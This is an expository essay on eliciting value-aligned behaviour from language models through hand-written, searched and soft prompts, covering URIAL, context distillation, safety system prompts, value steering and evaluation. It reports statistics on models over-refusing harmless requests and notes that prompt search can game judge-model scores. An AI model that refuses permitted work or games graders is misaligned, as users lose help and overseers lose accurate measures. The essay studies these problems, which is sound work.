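# Automatic and hand-written prompts for eliciting value-aligned behaviour from language models

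## Prompts, aligned behaviour and the argument for automation

A prompt is anything a person or program adds to a language model's input, apart from the request itself, to shape the model's output. Developers use prompts to set a model's tone, task or limits without retraining it. Most commercial chatbots run with a system prompt, which a developer sets and which precedes every conversation. Companies rely on system prompts for serious matters. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in 2026, it found that they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its earlier models had. It largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt of its chat service.

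People usually write such prompts by hand. Researchers have also developed automatic methods, which either search for good wordings or train a prompt as a list of numbers rather than words. There is an argument that these methods should replace hand-writing wherever the aim is value-aligned behaviour, meaning responses that fit stated values. It has four premises, which need some background to state precisely.

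### How a prompt changes what a model writes

A language model writes by continuing text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens so far. It picks one, adds it to the end, and computes again. If C stands for the text already in the input and x₁, x₂, x₃ for the tokens that follow, the probability of a whole continuation X is

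P(X | C) = P(x₁ | C) × P(x₂ | C, x₁) × P(x₃ | C, x₁, x₂) × …

C appears in every factor. Put different text there and every factor can change.

The model gets these probabilities from its training data, so the effect of a phrase depends on what tended to follow it in training. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested this on a small open model, Olmo-3-7B. They replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout a late portion of the training data, retrained the model on it, and then gave it maths problems with "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt. The model solved 17% of them, while a version trained on the unedited data solved 6%. With "Think step by step" in the prompt, the edited model solved 15%. This is one small model on one kind of task, but it is a reason to be careful about judging a prompt by how sensible it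 sounds.

A prompt's effect also depends heavily on the kind of model that receives it. A base model is trained only to predict text. Given "How do I unblock a sink?" it may answer, or it may add three more questions, as if continuing a forum page. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, left wholly unprompted models out of their human comparisons because such models would rarely have kept to a dialogue format. An instruction-tuned model is further trained to follow instructions, and often for safety, so it answers or declines by default.

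The gap between the two can depend on very few words. Wang and colleagues fixed the opening of the base model's reply and let the model continue. (These words come after the request, so they are not prompts in the sense used above.) When the reply opened with "I'm sorry", the model refused dangerous requests but also harmless ones, such as how to stop a Python process. When it opened with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", the model gave harmful answers to 0.2% of unsafe requests, compared with 42.4% when the spacing and punctuation around "Okay" were different. A base model is evidently capable of either behaviour, and a small cue can determine which one it produces. Training has already shifted an instruction-tuned model's behaviour to some extent, which leaves less for a prompt to change. An impressive result on a base model therefore may not carry over to the chat models people use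 now.

### Two senses of value-aligned behaviour

In one sense, a model's behaviour is value-aligned when it meets standards that are the same for every user. The best-known set comes from Askell and colleagues, who called an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful model makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for details it lacks. An honest model gives accurate information and is calibrated, so claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A harmless model avoids offence and discrimination, and politely refuses to aid dangerous acts. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that these standards conflict when a user wants help with something harmful, and that people and cultures differ over what counts as harm.

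Companies now publish fuller statements of the same kind. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) groups the company's guidance on model behaviour around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

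In the other sense, behaviour is value-aligned when it fits the values of a particular person or group. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model's ability to take on a specified perspective "steerable pluralism". *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation, which means steering a model to one user's values, as a case of this.

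We can't assume that a model which meets the general standards will suit most people, partly because people disagree about whether a given reply meets them. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate model replies for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Raters of the same reply gave it different scores in 85.3% of cases. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. All the material concerned gender and came from a model without safety filtering, so blander replies might divide people less. But a single harmlessness score still averages over any disagreement.

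Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, measured general quality and personal fit on the same replies. They used 152 profiles from a questionnaire in which Americans reported how much they cared about each of 19 values, such as achievement and tolerance. An instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then gave advice on dilemmas in which some of these values conflicted. One language model graded the logic of each reply from 1 to 5. Another scored the values each reply expressed, and the researchers used rank correlation to compare the order of those values with the user's own, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

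With no personalisation, the replies averaged 3.995 for logic and only 0.131 for fit. A prompt that named the values most relevant to that user and that dilemma raised fit to 0.372, while logic fell to 3.811. Naming the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity instead left fit almost unchanged, at 0.133. The unpersonalised replies therefore had the best logic and the worst fit. Logic is only one part of general quality, and human readers saw a smaller change than the fit scores, which are correlations, might suggest. They rated the presence of the targeted values at 4.62 out of 6 with the prompt and 4.44 without it. Still, one could not tell from the logic score how badly the unpersonalised replies matched their readers. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found something similar for organisations. In one domain, models with much the same accuracy differed widely in how far their decision process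 followed the organisation's values.

Matching a person's own values also doesn't prove that a model behaves well in general. In the theory that Poole and Jahanbakhsh use, no value is good or bad in itself, so a reply that recommends a little deceit might suit a user who prizes wealth and status very well. They also warn that advice is likely to persuade people more when it matches their values, which is as useful to a manipulator as to an adviser.

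### Three kinds of prompt

Suppose a developer wants a model to decline dangerous requests without lecturing the user. There are three kinds of prompt that might do it.

A **hand-written prompt** is ordinary language that a person composes and revises. For this aim it could read: "If a request would help someone cause serious harm, decline in one sentence, do not moralise, and offer a safe alternative if there is one. Help with everything else." Real ones run far longer. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) tells the model to help by default, to decline only where helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm", and to keep a conversational tone when it does decline. A hand-written prompt can also contain in-context examples, which are sample exchanges for the model to imitate. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes one in which a parent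 wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. The model declines to draw Sonic in a single sentence and offers a skateboarding axolotl. (The worry there is copyright and not danger, but the manner is the one our developer is after.)

A **searched prompt** is also in ordinary language, but a program finds it. The program might start with the developer's sentence above and have a language model propose fifty rewordings. It tests each one on a few hundred requests and takes off points for every dangerous answer, needless refusal and sermon. It then keeps the best five and has the model write variations on those. After some rounds it might settle on: "Harm desk rule. Real danger: short no, then another option. All else: full answer. No sermons." A person can read this prompt, but the program kept the wording only because it scored well.

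A **soft prompt** is a sequence of vectors, or long lists of numbers, that a developer supplies to a model in place of words. Models normally convert each token of text into such a vector before processing it. A soft prompt might have 20 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, with the first vector beginning 0.021, −1.374, 0.508. To find these 81,920 numbers, the developer collects dangerous and harmless requests, along with the replies the model should give, and uses gradient descent, a method of repeated small corrections, to adjust the vectors until those replies become more probable. *Prompt tuning* trains vectors only at the model's input layer, while *prefix-tuning* trains vectors that act inside every layer, as extra material for the model's attention mechanism to draw on.

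In *How to Ask the AI*, a survey of prompting for general users, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list searched prompts under "automated construction" and soft prompts under "learnable prompts". They note that soft prompts need task-specific training data and that automated construction is more complex to set up than ordinary prompting.

None of these methods changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, so the old behaviour returns if the developer deletes the prompt. Fine-tuning trains the weights on new examples. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with counting. If a model is given the numbers from 1 to 63 as a prompt, it will assign a very high probability to 64 coming next. Fine-tuning it on the same list will not make 64 likely at the start of a new text, though the model will pick up the pattern if someone begins to count. In their notation, prompting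 uses P(X | C), the probability of a text given the context, while fine-tuning changes P(X), the probabilities the model assigns to text in general.

Soft prompts are easy to confuse with fine-tuning because both are produced by gradient descent, but training a soft prompt adjusts only the prompt's vectors, while fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights. Further training can also move a prompt's effect into the weights. Askell and colleagues did this through context distillation, which trains a model without the prompt to give the same probabilities as the original model with it. Deleting the prompt then no longer removes its effect.

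### How to tell whether a prompt works

Studies of safety prompts, which are meant to make a model decline harmful requests, rely mainly on two rates. The *harmful-compliance rate* is the share of harmful requests the model carries out. The *over-refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests it wrongly declines. Either rate is nearly useless alone, as a hypothetical test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests shows.

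| Invented prompt | Harmful requests carried out | Harmless requests declined | Harmful-compliance rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Refuse everything" | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0% | 100% |
| "Answer everything" | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100% | 0% |
| "Decline only real dangers" | 4 of 100 | 7 of 100 | 4% | 7% |

The prompt "Refuse everything" scores perfectly if harmful compliance is the only measure, but it makes the chatbot unusable.

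Models that refuse fewer harmless requests do not consistently comply with more harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates on 21 instruction-tuned models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless requests but gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had both rates under 1%. Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of harmful ones. These figures compare models, not prompts, but they show that neither rate can be inferred from the other.

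Somebody also has to decide which requests are harmless, and that decision affects which refusals count as errors. Anthropic's Opus 5 prompt forbids help with malicious code even when the user gives a good reason such as education. If the model refuses a security teacher's request for such code, the refusal could count as an error or as the policy working as intended, depending on who labelled the test.

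A model can rarely produce harmful replies or refuse harmless questions and still be unhelpful, for example if it answers every harmless question vaguely. Studies therefore also need to measure general usefulness, such as by testing accuracy on ordinary tasks or rating how well replies answer the question.

Much of this scoring is now done by a *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's responses. Judges are cheap and fast, but they make mistakes. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different model families, which largely agreed about over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance. Poole and Jahanbakhsh checked their logic judge against human raters. Both ranked the three tested conditions in the same order, but they scored the most heavily personalised replies, which came from a model with extra trained weights, differently: the judge gave them 3.41 and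 people gave them 3.88. A narrow win on judge-model scores is therefore weak evidence that one prompt is better than another. The evidence is weaker still if a search program used the same judge to choose the winning prompt, because the program may have found wording that raises the judge's scores without improving the responses for users.

### The argument for automation

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

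1. **Good prompts are costly.** Writing a prompt that reliably produces value-aligned behaviour takes skilled labour and repeated testing.
2. **Ordinary users cannot write them.** Most of the people who would benefit from such a prompt lack the skill to produce it.
3. **Automatic prompts do at least as well.** On the same model and the same measures, searched or soft prompts match hand-written ones or beat them.
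4. **What is lost is small.** Whatever developers give up by not writing the prompt themselves, such as the ability to read it, correct it or move it to another model, matters little beside the gain.

Therefore developers should produce prompts for value-aligned behaviour automatically.

The conclusion is about developers because Zhang and colleagues judge that ordinary users cannot do the training and optimisation that both kinds of automatic prompt require. So even if every premise holds, a user with unusual values still depends on someone else to run the program.

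The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which combines several claims. It could be true for soft prompts but false for searched ones, or true for harmful compliance but untested for any particular person's values. It doesn't specify whether the automatic prompt has to match a hand-written line that a researcher typed in a minute as a baseline or a system prompt that a company has revised for years. Premise 4 also combines separate claims, because a searched prompt is text that someone can read and edit, while a soft prompt is 81,920 numbers.

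## Hand-written prompts and what they achieve

Premise 3 compares automatic prompts with hand-written ones, so a fair test requires knowing roughly how much a hand-written prompt can do. A few pages of ordinary text can turn a base model into a passable assistant, but a prompt's effect on an instruction-tuned model can fade within a single conversation.

### The helpful, honest and harmless prompt

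In an early test at Anthropic in 2021, Askell and colleagues gave a 4,600-word prompt to base models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate AI assistant. Two of the researchers wrote it ad hoc, before the team had built any evaluations, and did not optimise it for scores. These examples made another conversation with a courteous assistant the most likely continuation of the text.

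To measure the effect, the researchers wrote about 200 test items, each with a request, a better reply and a worse one. Roughly 50 items concerned helpfulness, 50 honesty, 50 harmlessness, and the rest other behaviour. For each reply a to a request q, they computed

I(a, q) = log [ P(a | q) / P(a) ]

which is high when the request makes the reply much more probable than it would be on its own. A model got an item right if the better reply had the higher number. The prompt raised accuracy, and larger models gained more from it.

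The same pattern was sharper for toxicity. Larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones without the prompt, but less with it. Askell and colleagues noted that methods designed specifically for toxicity, such as filtering a model's output, can reduce it much more.

None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet the prompted models did better on the harmlessness items and often avoided harmful behaviour in open conversation. They had apparently inferred a character from the examples and applied it in situations the examples didn't cover. Askell and colleagues called this "mildly encouraging but unsurprising", since larger models were already known to be better at drawing inferences from context.

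The prompt lowered some test scores, mainly for small models. On two tests of writing Python code, small models did worse with the prompt, probably because it confused them, while the 13-billion and 52-billion models did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting a missing word, models of every size lost a little accuracy. Trivial formatting changes affected the Lambada scores much more than the prompt did.

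Hired raters also chatted with pairs of models and picked the more helpful and honest reply, about 6,000 times. They slightly preferred models with the full 14-conversation prompt to models with only one conversation, so a single conversation seems to have provided much of the full prompt's benefit.

Askell and colleagues did not expect prompting to produce fully aligned behaviour. They worried that a prompt might only get a model to imitate a blend of its training data. For example, an honest assistant should be accurate about its own abilities, but a model imitating an honest-sounding character might imply that it can book a flight when it can't. The models scored best on the honesty items but still made things up in conversation, so the items evidently did not fully measure honesty. The researchers also doubted that prompt design would carry over easily to models trained in other ways,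 such as by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good outputs. All current chat models have had training of that sort.

### Moving the prompt into the weights

A prompt of 4,600 words is a nuisance to keep. It uses computing power, and it takes up part of the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. Context distillation gets round both problems by moving the prompt's effect into the weights. Askell and colleagues trained the model to minimise this loss:

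L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

C is the prompt and X is text from a large general corpus. The original model is p₀, and p_θ is the copy in training, with weights θ. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

D_KL( p ‖ q ) = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

It is zero only when the two sets are identical. Suppose that the original model, with the prompt, opens a certain reply with "Sorry" 60% of the time and "Sure" 40% of the time, and that without the prompt the figures are 10% and 90%. (These numbers are invented.) The loss for that token starts at

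0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.9) ≈ 0.75

Gradient descent then adjusts θ until the copy gives probabilities close to 60% and 40%. Because the prompt C appears only on the original model's side of the formula, the copy learns to give these probabilities without it.

Fine-tuning directly on the 14 conversations would be simpler, but it would train the model to predict those particular conversations, and the small dataset would make overfitting likely. Distillation can use as much ordinary text as the developer likes, and could in principle handle a prompt too long for the context window. It matched prompting on many but not all of the tests, and raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time.

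### URIAL and the claim that alignment is mostly style

If an unpolished prompt can do this much, the base model may already have been capable of good behaviour. Later researchers tested this idea on open models with much shorter prompts. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) used the 13-billion-parameter base version of Llama-2. For each request, a program fetched about nine similar requests, with good answers, from a pool of 9,716. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the resulting replies to those of an older OpenAI model 78.4% of the time, up from 11.4% with no examples. Examples picked at random still gave 62.9%.

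Refusals were less reliable. When Han asked for a brutal roast full of swearing, the model politely declined in some samples and abused the user in others. Han suspected the cause was the mix of refusals and ordinary answers in the retrieved examples.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) replaced the fetched examples with one fixed prompt called URIAL. It opens with a description of a helpful, polite, honest and harmless assistant, adapted from the system prompt of Llama-2's chat version. Three in-context examples follow: a user asks about renewable energy, the model plays a detective who must get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole some money.

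The researchers rewrote the answers in ChatGPT's style, with an engaging opening, a numbered list where appropriate and a short summary. The answer about torture comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests something constructive. The whole prompt has 1,011 tokens, or 671 words.

Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 1,000 requests and had OpenAI models score the responses on six qualities from 1 to 5. With a bare question-and-answer template, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 averaged 2.90. URIAL raised that to 4.33, close to the official chat version's 4.47. On two stronger base models, URIAL beat the official versions, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral-7B and by 4.74 to 4.67 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. Another set of three examples did equally well on Mistral-7B. Adding five more examples, one of them about safety, raised the smaller Llama-2's safety score from 4.29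 to 4.97 but lowered its other scores.

Lin and colleagues also tried to show why so little text is enough. They had the chat version of Llama-2 answer 1,000 requests, then checked which token the base model would have chosen at each point given the same preceding text. The base model's first choice matched the chat model's token 77.7% of the time, and its top three choices included that token 92.2% of the time. The differences were mostly near the start of replies and in words that convey style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

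They took this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2023 after fine-tuning a model called LIMA on only 1,000 examples. According to this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities during its initial training on text, and alignment training mostly teaches it which style to use with people.

However, counting tokens may understate the effect of alignment training. A reply that starts with "Sorry" will usually continue very differently from one that starts with "Sure", but the count treats that first word as a difference of only one token. At every position after the first, the base model was also continuing a reply that the chat model had begun, so it already had an aligned opening to build on.

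### Evidence against the claim

URIAL's scores look weaker on other tests. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compares base models using URIAL with their official instruction-tuned versions on MT-Bench, a standard benchmark of two-turn conversations that a judge model scores out of 10.

| Model | Base model with URIAL | Instruction-tuned version |
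|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.75 | 7.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

Both near-ties are models from the original URIAL study. The gap was much larger for newer models, presumably because companies had become better at instruction-tuning. Most of it came from the second turn, where Llama-3-70B scored 5.09 with URIAL and 8.51 when tuned. Longer examples can partly fix this, since URIAL's all stop after one exchange. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns, the second-turn score of another model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

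Some of URIAL's success also came from its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues had set the models always to choose the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. With those settings and no prompt, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Zhao and colleagues then tested the parts of the prompt separately and found that the written rules made little difference, while each added example helped on the first turn. Adding high-quality examples brought further gains up to somewhere between 10 and 30 examples. Using a program to search for the best extra examples improved results more, but the base models still scored below the tuned models.

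How much a prompt can elicit depends on the behaviour. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) tested URIAL on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. On a set of harmful requests, the model's harm score fell from 3.84 to 1.29, compared with 1.00 for the chat version, and its toxicity fell to zero. But the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 34% to 41%, while the chat version reached 68%. Accuracy on school maths rose from 3.7% to 4.9%, while the chat version reached 23.0%. The 13-billion-parameter model gained more on truthfulness, rising from 23% to 50%, still well below its chat version's 71%.

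By the helpful, honest and harmless standard, a short prompt achieved most of the harmlessness but much less of the honesty. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base models on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and the models' harm scores went up. The models were safer with a prompt that included one well-written refusal than after this fine-tuning.

Judge models can hide this unevenness. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 chat examples and another on 1,000 maths examples. The chat-trained copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths-trained copy 46.5%. Yet a GPT-4o judge rated the chat-trained copy's answers better 84.4% of the time, apparently because they read more like a chatbot's. Since similar judges produced URIAL's best results, some of its lead may come from tone. The paper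 also found that style errors largely disappeared after 100 training examples, while reasoning kept improving with more, and called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

Part of the dispute is about words, since nobody had said how little training counts as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition:

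C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

T is a task, δ is a target score and θ is the model's weights. P is any program that may use the model, and len(P) is its length in bits. The formula gives the length of the shortest program that reaches the target. Prompts, fine-tuning datasets and extra weights all count as parts of such a program, so one can compare them on a single scale. The hypothesis is that a good base model makes this length small for many difficult tasks.

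Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a program of only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the base model Olmo3-32B's score on school maths from under 30% to 72.2%. Prompts worked best when the program had to be very short, but their gains were modest. The highest scores required training data or extra weights. The smaller Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score. After the developers' own instruction-tuning, going beyond about 10,000 bits made little further difference to the score.

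This supports a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which the base model largely has the abilities already but a short prompt often can't bring out all of them. The tasks were maths, translation and following instructions, so the result doesn't settle how much of a model's honesty or restraint a prompt can bring out.

### System prompts against safety training

Most developers work with instruction-tuned models, and their practical question is whether a prompt can replace safety training. A student in a Harvard course on AI alignment tested this on two small reasoning models from the DeepSeek family. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B had little safety training, while RealSafe-R1-8B had a good deal.

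The student wrote three system prompts. The first was minimal and asked in four sentences for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant that refuses unsafe requests briefly. The second listed eight principles, such as respect for privacy and "Harmlessness first". The third gave about thirty lines of specific rules, such as not helping with weapons or financial scams. The student ran each model with every combination of the three prompts and with no system prompt.

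In each run, the models received 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that sound suspicious, 50 of them especially difficult. One harmless request was for instructions on writing a suspicious-looking email to test a company's spam filter.

Every prompt made the DeepSeek model refuse far more of the harmful requests, and with a suitable prompt it came within 5% of the refusal rate of RealSafe, the safety-trained model. It also refused the difficult harmless requests about half as often as RealSafe, and the other harmless requests between a fifth and a tenth as often. On these two measures together, the prompted model did better than RealSafe.

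RealSafe was easy to beat, though, since it declined 98% to 100% of the difficult harmless requests. The two models were also built on different base models, Llama and Qwen, so safety training may not explain the whole difference. Results varied a lot between the three runs, and the student ran no significance tests. Prompts can evidently compete with safety training that makes a model refuse too many harmless requests, but these results don't show that prompts can generally replace safety training.

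More detailed prompts were not reliably better, but the minimal prompt caused the most over-refusal on the DeepSeek model, perhaps because a vague instruction to be harmless doesn't specify what to refuse and the model defaults to caution. Neither principles nor rules performed consistently better than the other.

The student also tried the prompts on three commercial models, where they increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, probably because a safety prompt makes a model more likely to refuse any request. A developer would have had to test each model to learn which prompts gave the lowest over-refusal on the difficult requests. Principles did for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and rules did for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

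### Prompts for particular values

Developers already train models for most of the behaviour that safety prompts are meant to elicit, but a prompt meant to fit a model to one person's values may require behaviour that the model's training discouraged. Much of the research on this second kind of prompt uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values: benevolence, universalism, self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

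Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, tested one of the simplest possible prompts. They had a 13-billion-parameter model without safety guardrails continue 1,000 everyday dialogues. The baseline instruction was "Generate a short response." The test instruction added that the response should align with a named value.

A classifier then checked whether the value was present before and after the reply. For each value v they computed

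S_v = Gains + Retains − Losses − 0.5 × Neutrals

Gains are dialogues where the value appeared only after the reply, and Retains are those that had it both before and after. Losses had it only before, and Neutrals never had it. The self-direction prompt produced 550 Gains, 292 Retains, 18 Losses and 140 Neutrals, so its score was 550 + 292 − 18 − 70 = 754. Abbo and Belpaeme rescaled each score so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best. On this scale, the self-direction prompt scored 0.85, up from 0.39 with the baseline. The average across all ten values rose from 0.57 to 0.83. Conformity improved least, from 0.44 to 0.54.

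The main weakness of this result is the classifier. In a validation test it labelled only 52% of texts correctly for self-direction, the value with the largest gain, and 82% for conformity, the value with the smallest. It might count a reply as expressing self-direction just because the reply mentions freedom. The direction of the result is believable, since every value improved, but the size is uncertain.

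Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, tested whether prompted values relate to one another as they do in people. Their prompts begin, for example, "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", and add a sentence on what that involves. They gave seven prompted models the same questionnaires that psychologists give people. They used the answers to map how the ten values relate to one another, then measured how closely this matched the human map, where 1 is a perfect match. Most scores were around 0.8. Models told to value tradition or security also leaned towards conservative politics, as people with those values tend to. So one or two sentences can produce a coherent pattern of values and not just a few keywords. However, the models were playing a person who fills in a form, which is quite different from advising a user who holds those values.

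Neither study looked at long conversations, in which the user may want something other than what the prompt asks for. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) ran ten-turn conversations between three instruction-tuned models and another model that played the user. The topics set self-direction against security, as in leaving a stable job for a freer one, or universalism against power, as in sharing useful information with rival teams. The system prompt specified which value the assistant should favour, and the simulated user pressed for the same value or the opposite one. The researchers also tested system prompts with automatic reminders and two methods that alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

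They tracked the outcome with a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from the activations how strongly a model is expressing each value. The score at turn t was

A_t = z_t(a) − z_t(b)

where z is the probe's standardised estimate, a is the value that the model favours by default and b is the opposing one. With no steering, all three models favoured self-direction over security and universalism over power.

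When the assistant and user promoted opposing values, the model's default value usually prevailed. It did so on average in 39 of 48 cases across the four methods, whether the assistant or the user was promoting it. A prompted value therefore had a good chance of prevailing against a determined user mainly when the model already favoured it.

Even then, the prompt's effect could fade. With a prompt for self-direction and a user who argued for security, Qwen3-14B started at 2.10 and dropped to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 1.13 to 0.40 over the ten turns, and only Llama-3.1-8B held steady.

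Prompts that opposed the model's default values worked less well. Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to favour power and paired with a user who also wanted power, had returned to favouring universalism by turn seven. It stayed on the side of power throughout when a judge model checked each reply and added a corrective instruction if the assistant drifted. On self-direction and security, these reminders did no better overall than the system prompt alone.

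The replies stayed fluent while the values changed, so a developer reading them might not notice the change. The activation methods shifted values in the intended direction more consistently, but they sometimes made the model repeat itself endlessly, which is easy to spot.

Liscio and colleagues did not check their probe against human judgement, and it estimated power especially poorly, with a correlation of 0.24 with the labels for that value on Qwen3-14B. The user was also simulated, and real people may push less consistently. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figures, but a test of a single reply is still a poor guide to how a model will respond by the tenth.

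### Hand-written prompts in late 2026

Companies now instil most of a chat model's values through training and use prompts for adjustments. OpenAI's October 2026 update to its Model Spec retired much of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI reasoned that more capable models need judgement for cases that instructions don't cover, and it is exploring training methods meant to teach models why its principles matter. It still writes the values in ordinary language but wants the model to learn them through training, much as context distillation in 2021 trained a model to behave as if 14 conversations were in its prompt.

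Under the update, models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people want, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. A developer can therefore ask for a blunt or cautious assistant and expect the model to comply, but no prompt is supposed to remove the boundaries.

Anthropic's system prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 adjust when the models refuse a request and how they do it. Changing the prompt is also the quickest fix when training falls short, because it doesn't require retraining. Anthropic did this for conversations about suicide and self-harm. But a system prompt applies only to the service that uses it, so a company that builds its own product on the same model has to write and test its own guidance.

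## The labour and expertise a good prompt requires

Premise 1 is that good prompts take skilled labour and repeated testing. Writing the words is often the easiest part. Two researchers wrote Anthropic's 14-conversation prompt ad hoc in 2021, and it still improved the models' behaviour. Most of the work comes afterwards, when someone has to find where a prompt fails, fix it without breaking something else, and do this again when the model changes.

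### Where the time goes

Finding failures is slow because nobody knows beforehand what they will be. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), a study of people who build applications on language models, describes a cycle in which developers run into unforeseen problems and add a rule to the prompt for each one. One participant described three developers spending an hour or two at a time sending the system queries and checking the logs. An undetected failure can be expensive. Air Canada's support chatbot invented a refund policy, and a tribunal held the airline to it.

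Each new rule then needs a test for side effects. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026), which cites the Air Canada case, warns that a change of wording can fix one behaviour and silently break three others if a team has no tests to catch it. The developers in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* often judged a small edit by looking at a handful of outputs. That will expose a prompt that fails half the time, but it will usually miss a rare failure. Suppose an edit makes a chatbot give a harmful answer in 1% of conversations. The chance that n randomly chosen conversations all look fine is

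(1 − 0.01)ⁿ

If a problem appears in 1% of conversations, the chance of missing it is 95% when a team checks 5 conversations and about 5% when it checks 300. A team that wants to be fairly sure of catching the problem therefore has to grade about 300 replies, and another 300 after the next edit.

The team also has to decide which changes in a model's answers count as problems. A model can answer the same request differently on two occasions, so some differences that appear after an edit are not caused by it. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda from a workshop on prompts in software development, lists as an open difficulty the need to define acceptable variation before testing whether an edit has made things worse.

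A developer who switches models may have to redo all of this work. In the Harvard student's tests, the best style of safety prompt differed between commercial models, so the developer can keep the old prompt as a draft but has to test it again. *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025) separates designing a prompt from managing it over time, and notes that researchers know little about whether managing prompts is worth the effort.

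### Twenty hours on one prompt

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) contains an unusually detailed record of one expert at work: Schulhoff, who had written a widely used guide to prompting. The task was to get GPT-4 to identify *entrapment* in posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Entrapment is a desire to escape an unbearable situation combined with a belief that every way out is blocked, and it is an important warning sign of a suicidal crisis.

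Two trained coders had labelled 221 posts. Schulhoff worked with 121 of them and a brief explanation of the concept, and the team kept the other 100 for a final test. The prompt was for sorting posts, not talking to people, so the case is only indirect evidence about value-aligned behaviour. But the labels made it possible to measure what each hour of work achieved.

The main measure was F1, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged posts that really show entrapment, with recall (R), the share of posts showing entrapment that the model flags:

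F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The work took 47 recorded steps and about 20 hours. At first the model offered mental health advice instead of labelling the posts, as if the writer were talking to it. This continued until Schulhoff switched to another version of GPT-4. The table gives results on the development posts.

| Prompt | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of entrapment only | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
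| Description and ten labelled posts | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Best prompt: description, ten examples with reasoning, a colleague's email pasted twice | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
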